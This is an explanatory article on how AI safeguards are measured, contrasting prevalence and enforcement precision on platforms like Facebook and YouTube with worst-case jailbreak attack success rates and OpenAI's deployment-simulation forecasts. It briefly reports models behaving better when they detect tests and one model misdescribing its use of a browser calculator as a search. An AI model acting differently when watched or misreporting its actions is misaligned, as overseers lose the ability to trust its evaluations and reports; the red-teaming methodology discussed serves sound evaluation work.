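# Prevalence and enforcement metrics versus worst-case attack success rates for AI safeguards

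## What are prevalence, enforcement precision and attack success rate?

Prevalence, enforcement precision and attack success rate (ASR) are three measures of how well a company controls harmful use of its AI models. Prevalence is the share of all views, conversations or conversation turns in a period that violate the company's policy on what people may do with its service. Enforcement precision is the share of enforcement actions, such as blocked answers or account bans, that were correct. ASR is the share of an attacker's goals that a grader judges achieved in a test with stated rules for attempts and grading. The first two measures come from social media moderation and describe ordinary use. ASR comes from computer security and describes what happens when someone tries to defeat the system.

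All three metrics apply to safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit harmful use of an AI model. The same safeguard can do well on one metric and badly on another. For example, a chatbot may give almost no harmful answers in a month of normal traffic and still fail nearly every time a skilled attacker spends an afternoon on it.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers usually combine several safeguards around a deployed model. The innermost is refusal training, which means training the model itself to decline prohibited requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, OpenAI trained the models to withhold prohibited biological, chemical and cybersecurity content, even when users try to trick them.

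Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that flag or block harmful requests or outputs. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on a sensitive field. If it does, a slower model determines which kind of threat, if any, the answer falls under and blocks the answer if the risk is high. On the two larger models of the family, another classifier monitors the model's internal activations, the numerical signals inside the network as it computes. When these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check has finished.

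Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so developers also review traffic afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. This can reveal an automated influence operation even if no single message looks suspicious.

The last layer is action against the account. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who may restrict, suspend or ban them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025.

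Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the security term "defense in depth" for stacking protections that are unreliable alone but together make misuse very difficult. The meaning of a safety figure therefore depends on which layers it covers. OpenAI, for example, runs one of its standard tests of resistance to attack on the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off. The result measures refusal training and gives little information about the full product, which should be harder to break. A count of harmful answers that reached users would reflect every real-time layer.

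### Counting right and wrong decisions

A classifier that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A true positive is a violating conversation that it flags, and a false positive is a harmless one that it flags by mistake. A false negative is a violating conversation that it misses. Everything else is a true negative. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a safeguard screens 10,000 conversations, of which 200 violate the rules:

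| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 98 (false positives) | 258 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

- The base rate, meaning how common violations are before any safeguard acts, is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
- Recall, the share of violating items that the safeguard catches, is 160 out of 200, or 80%.
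- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 98 out of 9,800, or 1%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 160 out of 258, or about 62%.

A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate is wrong in more than a third of its flags because harmless conversations outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1. The share of wrong flags grows as violations become rarer.

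The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) defines precision and recall the same way in its glossary for online platform moderators, and describes precision as a measure of collateral damage. It also defines accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct. Accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. The safeguard in the table is 98.6% accurate, but one that flagged nothing would still be 98% accurate.

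Raising recall usually lowers precision, because a team that flags more readily catches more violations but also flags more innocent users. Whether a missed violation is worse than a false positive depends on the harm. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* gives the example of an imminent risk of serious physical harm, where a platform may reasonably accept several false positives for every false negative it avoids.

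The same table also gives the prevalence. If the safeguard blocks everything it flags, 40 violating conversations out of 10,000 still get through, so the prevalence is 0.4%. In general, prevalence is the base rate multiplied by the share of violations missed, here 2% times 20%. A low prevalence can therefore mean either that the safeguard works well or that few people tried to do anything harmful.

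Some of these rates are also harder to measure than others. A company can estimate precision by re-checking a sample of its own enforcement actions. Recall and prevalence require looking at material that nobody flagged. Companies usually estimate prevalence by having reviewers label a random sample of all material. TSPA calls prevalence a "premium metric" because rare violations require very large samples and the labelling leads to little enforcement. Counting enforcement actions takes almost no work by comparison, but the count measures neither precision nor recall. For example, Anthropic's count of 1.45 million bans does not measure how many of the banned users had broken the rules or how many offenders kept their accounts.

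Prevalence also depends on what is counted. Facebook counts views because, it argues, content causes harm by being seen, and it compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one. Most chatbot answers are seen by only one person, and OpenAI forecasts prevalence per 100,000 conversation turns.

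### Attacks, attackers and budgets

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for one request but fail on others. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests, and developers fear this kind most because attackers don't have to redesign it for each request.

To measure an ASR, testers list goals, typically prohibited requests, and try to get the model to fulfil each one. A person or an automated grader decides whether each output counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate is normally the fraction of goals achieved, not the fraction of attempts that succeed. A study may allow one attempt per goal or several hundred, which can change the result enormously, so an ASR means little unless the study also reports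 how many attempts it allowed and how it judged success.

Testers also have to decide how sophisticated the attacker is. The simplest test replays known jailbreaks from a public collection. A stronger test uses an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender modifies the defence, the attacker can respond to the new version. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing such defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider anything less to have "very limited utility". Existing attacks were tuned against existing defences, so their failure against a new one may only show that nobody has adjusted them yet.

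No defence can stop an attacker with unlimited means, who could in principle steal the model and retrain it. Every test therefore assumes an attacker budget, meaning the attempts, time, skill, computing power and access the attacker is allowed. Access can make a large difference. In testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave outside specialists live feedback on how its classifiers labelled each attempt, which real attackers do not get. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a developer claims robustness only within a stated budget, an attack that exceeds it may be useful research but does not refute the claim.

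### Averages and maxima

The difference between the measures can be put formally. Let *h*(*x*) equal 1 if the safeguarded system produces a violating output for the input *x*, and 0 if it does not. Let *T* be the traffic that arrives in some period, *G* a list of harmful goals, and *a*(*g*) the input that an attack *a* constructs for the goal *g*. Let *B* be the set of all attacks that fit within the budget. Then:

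- prevalence = the average of *h*(*x*) over all *x* in *T*
- ASR of the attack *a* = the average of *h*(*a*(*g*)) over all *g* in *G*
- worst-case ASR = the maximum, over all attacks *a* in *B*, of the ASR of *a*

Prevalence is an average over the traffic *T*, which users determine, whereas ASR is an average over attempts in which the tester picks the goals and the attack. An ASR of 20% therefore does not mean that a fifth of users, or even a fifth of malicious users, obtain harmful help. A worst-case measure is based on the strongest attack the tester can find within the budget, regardless of how often anyone uses it.

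Averages and maximums have to be measured differently. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a maximum. In their example, a system fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they almost certainly couldn't tell the system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

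The definition above averages over goals before taking the maximum over attacks, so the same attack is used for every goal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends a stricter calculation that picks the best attack separately for each input and then averages. Suppose one jailbreak succeeds only on goals 1 to 3 out of ten, and another only on goals 4 to 6. The best single attack has an ASR of 30%, but an attacker who can use both achieves 60%. The first calculation is better suited to judging whether a universal jailbreak exists, and the second to estimating what a persistent attacker with several jailbreaks can achieve.

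Nobody can list all possible attacks on a modern AI system, so testers cannot compute the true maximum and instead report the strongest attack they found. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) showed that any such result is only a lower bound on the real risk, and that the gap can be very wide. One image classifier kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used to evaluate it, but its accuracy fell to zero under a stronger attack. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where a failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness because the search may have missed a better one. If the judge grades correctly, the measured worst case can err only by making the safeguard look stronger than it is, whereas a sampled prevalence figure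 can err in either direction.

Developers publish both kinds of number, sometimes in the same document. The GPT-5.6 system card includes a forecast of prevalence in ordinary use and a "worst-case defender success rate" at increasing attacker budgets.

### Two professional traditions

Prevalence and enforcement precision come from trust and safety, the work of writing and enforcing the rules of online platforms. A large platform cannot review everything on it, but its managers want to know how much harmful material users encounter and how many innocent people they penalize. Averages are a good way to measure both. However, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) cautions that counting how often people see content works for spam or offensive posts, where harm comes from wide exposure, but works badly for human trafficking, where offenders avoid being seen.

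Worst-case thinking is older than machine learning. Security engineers assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the secret key, a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people deceive learning systems and how to prevent it, brought this approach to AI. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, and even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that.

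Both traditions grew out of work on spam. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, dates the field to work in 2004 on fooling spam filters. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on the same problem, describes spammers and filters as locked in a perpetual arms race. Platform staff dealt with this problem daily. *Facebook Immune System*, by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, called protecting users an "adversarial learning problem" against well-funded opponents with full-time skilled labour. In a keynote on the work, Stein (2011) described a repeating cycle in which attackers change their methods once a defence takes hold. Moderators, then, are well aware of determined opponents. Prevalence includes those opponents' successes but weights them by volume, so it moves when a spammer gets a million messages through but not when someone extracts one dangerous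 answer from a chatbot.

AI developers have hired from both trust and safety and security. According to Stanford University's profile *Dave Willner*, Willner joined Facebook in 2008, became one of its original moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He later became OpenAI's first Head of Trust and Safety. On the security side, Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update* a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic to continue research on adversarial machine learning. Some teams now do both kinds of work. Jacob Klein built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase before becoming Anthropic's Head of Threat Intelligence. RSA Conference's profile *Jacob Klein* describes a team at Anthropic that investigates real misuse of the company's models and looks for new ways around its safeguards.

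## How do social media platforms measure violating content and enforcement?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published its first *Community Standards Enforcement Report* in May 2018. Each edition reports metrics separately for policy areas such as hate speech, nudity and terrorism. Meta treats prevalence as the most important metric, and YouTube publishes a similar rate for its videos. Both have described their methods in some detail and let outsiders review them.

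### Prevalence on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, which covers the last quarter of 2021, describes how Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that were of violating content. Meta samples views rather than posts, which gives widely seen posts more weight. At least two people judge whether each sampled item breaks the rules, and a third settles disagreements. Meta uses these judgments to estimate prevalence, which it publishes as a range. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed nudity that the rules forbid. The samples do not cover everything, but they include several languages and the parts of the platforms that account for over 90% of views.

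Meta uses simple random samples in some cases and stratified samples in others. In a stratified sample, analysts divide the views into groups and sample some groups more heavily, often to find more of the rare violations. To correct for this, they have to weight each group's violation rate by its share of all views. Suppose software rates 2% of views as high-risk, and reviewers label 1,000 views from that group and 1,000 from the rest. They find 50 violations among the high-risk views and one among the others. The raw share of violations is 51 in 2,000, or about 2.6%. But high-risk views are only 2% of the total, so the correct estimate is 2% × 5% plus 98% × 0.1%, or about 0.2%.

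Facebook originally presented views as one half of a larger formula. Schultz, in *Hard Questions*, a post that accompanied the 2018 report, gave the company's conceptual measure of harm:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

Facebook could count views but had no unit for severity. Schultz, the company's head of data analytics, said it could not numerically compare the severity of terrorist propaganda with that of child abuse images. Facebook instead ranked harms by priority, so that a nude photo posted in revenge on a former partner, for example, would move up the removal queue. The published figure counted only views. Separate figures for each policy area partly make up for this, but within an area, a view of a mild violation counts as much as a view of a severe one.

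Meta publishes only an upper limit for the rarest violations. Rosen reported in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* that terrorist content and child sexual exploitation were too rare on Facebook in early 2019 to measure with the usual method, so the company could estimate only that each accounted for fewer than three of every 10,000 views.

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 randomly chosen views and find no violations. The true rate might be zero, but a rate of 3 in 10,000 would also produce no violations in about 5% of such samples. Analysts can therefore rule out rates above 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but they can't tell a rate of 2 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in 10 million.

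An upper limit on prevalence depends on the size of the sample as well as on the amount of violating content. At the end of 2021 Meta gave the prevalence of terrorist propaganda on Facebook as "at most 0.05%", or five views in 10,000. This limit was higher than the one for 2019, but that doesn't mean terrorist content had become more common. Prevalence is least informative about some of the gravest harms, such as child sexual exploitation, for which Meta published no prevalence figure that quarter.

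Larger samples would lower the limits, but labelling them is expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach at Pinterest that uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a large language model to label it.

### Counting enforcement

Meta also publishes four figures about its own actions. Content actioned is the number of items, such as posts, photos and comments, that it removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. The proactive rate is the share of those items that Meta found before any user reported them. Appealed content is the number of items for which users asked Meta to reconsider its decision, and restored content is the number that Meta put back or uncovered. For Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, Meta reported:

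| Policy area | Prevalence | Content actioned | Proactive rate | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 799,400 | 363,900 |
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Terrorist propaganda | at most 0.05% | 7.7 million | 97.7% | 38,900 | 57,400 |
| Spam | not published | 1.2 billion | 99.6% | 21,600 | 54.1 million |

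Content actioned measures enforcement activity, which can rise without enforcement getting better. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who post the same malicious link 10 million times. When Meta detects the link and removes the posts, the count rises by 10 million. Counting rules also differ between platforms. Meta counts the removal of a post with four photos as five items on Facebook but as one on Instagram.

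The proactive rate can be high even when recall, the share of violations that a safeguard catches, is low. For example, a platform might have 10,000 violating posts. Its software finds 970, users report another 30, and the company removes all 1,000. The proactive rate is 97%, but recall is only 10% because 9,000 violating posts stay up. If users reported only 10 posts instead of 30, the proactive rate would rise to 99% even though the company removed fewer violations.

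Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97% by October 2021. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and gave this as a reason to focus on prevalence. Prevalence includes content that nobody detected, content that people saw before Meta removed it, and content that a reviewer wrongly left up.

Appeals and restores are an incomplete record of enforcement mistakes. Users may appeal a correct decision or not appeal a wrong one, and Meta restores some content without an appeal. According to the table, Meta restored 54.1 million pieces of spam but received only 21,600 appeals. Rosen explains that Meta may restore posts when a link it had identified as malicious stops being harmful.

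Enforcement precision is a better guide to mistakes. Meta began publishing a global precision figure in the third quarter of 2025. It estimates this figure by re-checking a sample of the content it acted on, according to Meta's *Precision*.

### Precision and prevalence in 2026

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's earlier *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) used a more flattering measure, reporting that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because a platform that removes 1% of all content and is wrong in 10% of those removals has wrongly removed 0.1% of all content.

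A company can also raise its precision by not acting on doubtful cases. In January 2025, Meta decided to focus its proactive enforcement on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today objected that a platform will naturally make fewer mistakes if it removes far less content. This objection applies more to the number of mistakes than to precision, which would stay the same if correct and incorrect removals fell by the same percentage.

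The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that Facebook cut its hate speech removals by 79% with little or no effect on prevalence. The institute argues that either users would never have seen most of the removed posts, or the metric fails to capture the hate speech they do see. The first explanation is plausible, because posts with few views hardly affect prevalence. A third possibility is that Facebook narrowed its definition of hate speech, which would reduce removals and keep measured prevalence down. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

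The institute would also prefer a rate per person. It estimates 577,430 views of hateful material a year for every 100,000 Australian Facebook users, or nearly six per user. This rate is easier to picture than a small percentage, but it still depends on Meta's judgement of what counts as hate speech.

In most policy areas Meta reported stable prevalence for the first half of 2026. The exceptions were nudity and graphic violence:

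| | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

The prevalence of graphic violence rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, an increase of about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. If that is right, its safeguards may have worked as well as before while people posted more violent material.

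Meta credits the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but some of the fall on Facebook may come from a change in how Meta measures prevalence. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published that March, that nudity on Instagram had "appeared to increase" in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because of changes to reviewer training and workflows. It also announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence.

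### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube launched its equivalent of prevalence, the violative view rate, in April 2021. It is the estimated share of video views in a quarter that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Google's *Transparency Report* lists a rate of 0.63–0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% for the last quarter of 2024. Most of the decline happened before the end of 2019.

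*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube samples views to estimate this rate. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube divides views into four bands by score, plus a fifth group for videos without one. Every day it samples thousands of views, taking disproportionately many from the high-risk bands, and sends the videos to human reviewers. It adjusts how many views it takes from each group daily, using results from the previous 90 days.

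This makes the estimate more precise for the same amount of labelling. Barnett gives a hypothetical example with a true rate of 0.2% and a sample of 4,000 views a day. The standard deviation of the daily estimate (its typical error) is 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Combining three months of daily estimates reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 percentage points.

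YouTube's rate is hard to compare with Meta's figures because it combines every rule except those on spam into a single number, while Meta reports each policy area separately, and the two companies have different rules. Policy changes also complicate comparisons over time. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in the rate in early 2025 to YouTube's stricter policy on online gambling. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube declined to disclose the total number of violating views when it launched the metric.

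### Outside reviews

Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018 to assess its metrics. According to Princeton SPIA (2019), Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University chaired the group, whose members were paid but were not Facebook employees. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019) gives Facebook's account of the findings. The group considered the metrics reasonable and likened prevalence to the way authorities measure crime. It also found Facebook's procedure for auditing the accuracy of its reviews well designed "if executed as described", which left open whether Facebook followed it. The group's 15 recommendations included reporting the accuracy of enforcement, and Meta released its first global precision figures six years later.

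The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and the controls used to produce them. It concluded, in an opinion included in Meta's report, that Meta's statements about both were fair in all material respects, but it gave no assurance about Meta's policies or about whether Meta had labelled and removed content correctly. EY also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques could produce materially different results. The opinion is good evidence that Meta calculated its metrics as it said it did, but the metrics depend on labels that EY did not check.

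Google commissioned and funded a review of YouTube by Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Barnett judged the sampling method statistically sound, but did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions and had no access to the underlying data or code.

None of these reviews established how often reviewers mislabel sampled content, and when violations are rare, even a small error rate can distort measured prevalence. Suppose 0.1% of views are violating and reviewers catch all of them, but also mislabel 0.1% of harmless views as violating. The measured prevalence would be about 0.2%, twice the true figure.

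### Harm concentrated on some users

Even a perfect prevalence estimate would not measure how many people see violating content. Suppose 100 teenagers each view 2,000 posts in a week, and 100 of those 200,000 views are of violating posts. Prevalence is 0.05% whether every teenager sees one violating post or ten teenagers see ten each.

Internal surveys at Instagram counted affected users rather than violating content. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), Bejar told a US Senate subcommittee that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. The research team's initial figure was 24.4%. Bejar, a former Facebook engineering leader, had returned as a consultant in 2019 and raised the findings with Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in 2021.

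One of the surveys later became public as a court exhibit, Instagram (2024). In mid-2021 Instagram asked a random sample of users about five issues each, drawn from a list of 22, and 51.6% said they had experienced at least one of their five in the past week. The list included app crashes and too many ads, so this figure is not a rate of abuse. In the same survey, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 said they had been targets of bullying in the past week. By comparison, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05–0.06% of views in the last quarter of 2021.

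Part of the gap comes from dividing by views instead of people. This especially affects private messages, because a message to one person adds very little to a measure that weights content by its audience, however much it distresses the recipient. Of the survey respondents who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages.

Prevalence measures only content that breaks a platform's rules, so even a large sample also leaves out problems that the rules don't cover. Bejar testified that during his earlier period at Facebook, which ended in 2015, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically violate company policy. He wanted companies to report regularly what percentage of teenagers had experienced unwanted sexual advances, and accused Meta of answering evidence of harm by talking about prevalence.

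Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the surveys and the prevalence data were different types of data and did not conflict, The Hill reported in *Former Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill*. He added that such surveys had led Meta to create features including warnings on comments. Both sets of figures can be accurate, but Facebook's 2021 claim that prevalence "provides the most complete picture" of its progress is hard to defend if more than one in ten of its youngest Instagram users received unwanted sexual advances in a single week.

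Michigan Public (2023) reported that state lawsuits against Meta relied on evidence from Bejar. In August 2026, Meta settled with attorneys general from across the country and reached a separate agreement with Texas. The two agreements require many changes to Facebook and Instagram and could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

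## How do AI developers estimate harmful output in ordinary use?

Meta and YouTube estimate prevalence by sampling past views. AI developers would like to know the rate of harmful output before they release a model, when it has no traffic to sample. OpenAI estimates this rate with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the new model in place of the old one.

### Deployment simulation

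Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
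4. A language model labels each reply, using fixed grading instructions for each category of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it labels as violations is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

A second advantage of using real conversations is that models are less likely to mistake them for tests. Models can often tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and almost all conversations from traditional evaluations.

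Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions for 20 categories before seeing the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. Across all four releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 violations per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

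For GPT-5.4, a much simpler method did about as well as the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better where behaviour had changed, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to predict these cases, but nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be.

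The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation software and the live product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The remaining error comes from changes in what users ask.

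Outside researchers generally cannot repeat this work because OpenAI and other developers keep user conversations private. Williams and colleagues tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64% of comparisons. Outsiders could use this method for a rough check on a developer's claims.

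### The forecast for GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy.

To judge whether the new model was better or worse, OpenAI compared this simulation with a simulation of GPT-5.5, not with real GPT-5.5 traffic. Errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out in this comparison. For example, if the grader misses a third of each model's violations, both rates are too low but their ratio is still correct.

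The comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Only two categories changed by a statistically significant amount. Violations involving sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the rise in sexual content did not materially alter the model's risk. The rise may be a false alarm, because OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of one in each category and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, that standard would produce about one false alarm.

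OpenAI also reports a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2, which it calculated by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with its actual behavior. This test measures how closely the simulation matches the live product, but it leaves out the error that arises when users start asking for different things, so the GPT-5.6 forecast could be off by more than a factor of 1.2. OpenAI could not fairly check its previous forecast, for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

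OpenAI's sample was also limited to ChatGPT conversations. It excluded multimodal conversations, such as those with images, and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. Leaving out these users could matter a great deal for deliberate misuse, since someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to opt out. If users who opt out violate the rules more often than others, the forecast is too low.

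However, the forecast covers what the model writes before the outer safeguards act. Classifiers may block some of the 8.6 harassing replies, so fewer should reach users, but the forecast doesn't include an estimate of how many.

Changes in measurement make it risky to compare these rates with older ones. Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, about seven times the forecast for GPT-5.6, but only 5.2 mental health violations, compared with roughly 20 in the newer forecast. It would be odd for the models to have improved so much on harassment while getting so much worse on mental health. Changes to the graders, policies or simulation more likely explain at least part of both differences.

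OpenAI does not include the ChatGPT forecast in every safety report. The model safety section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, reports results on difficult prompts but does not forecast prevalence in ChatGPT. OpenAI did simulate more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

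### Production benchmarks

OpenAI's production benchmarks test models on difficult conversations that resemble real ones, chosen because existing models were not yet handling them well. OpenAI created the benchmarks because its models had begun to score so well on an older test that it could no longer measure progress. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so despite their name, the benchmarks do not estimate how often violations happen in production.

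The difference is enormous. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues give both the failure rate on these hard cases and the rate in real conversations:

| Category | Failures on hard cases | Violations per 100,000 real turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

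On the benchmark of hard cases, GPT-5.4 failed on violence more than twice as often as on sexual content, but in real use, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. No single multiplier converts benchmark failure rates to real rates, because the benchmark rate is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and over 1,200 times the real rate for violence.

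Hard cases are not very reliable for predicting whether the real rate will rise or fall either. When the real rate in a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, the benchmarks predicted the direction correctly for 7 of 13 changes, compared with 12 of 13 for deployment simulation. Three of the benchmarks' six misses were on extremism, where the benchmark recorded no failures for any of the four models, while the real rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

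A benchmark of this kind is still useful for finding weaknesses that an average would hide. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it tested the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad responses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 9.9% of replies in conversations about self-harm were unacceptable, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model on real users.

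Such hard conversations may be too rare to affect the average, or the trial may have been too small to detect a change. OpenAI promised to investigate. For now, the result on real users is better evidence about typical conversations, while the benchmark is more informative about what might happen in unusually difficult ones.

### Users in a mental health crisis

OpenAI has also published estimates per user, the kind of figure that Bejar wanted from Meta. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many users showed possible signs of a crisis in a given week, and how many messages contained such signs. Raicu, director of the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The last column applies the percentages to that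 total:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the percentages had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent.

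The rate per user is higher than the rate per message because one worrying message is enough to count a person for the whole week. If 100 people each send 100 messages, and three of one person's messages suggest a crisis, the rate is 1% of users but 0.03% of messages. The rate per user also rises with the length of the period, because more people would show at least one sign in a month than in a week, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

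OpenAI cautioned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. Signs of crisis are so rare that many of the people flagged may not be in crisis. OpenAI had to infer a person's condition from what they typed, whereas Instagram's surveys asked users directly about their experiences.

These percentages describe users, not failures by ChatGPT. They count a person who mentions suicide whether the response is good or dangerous. The figures are therefore closer to a base rate for how often the model faces situations where a bad answer could do serious harm. OpenAI estimated that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in these areas, but it did not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% of sensitive conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%.

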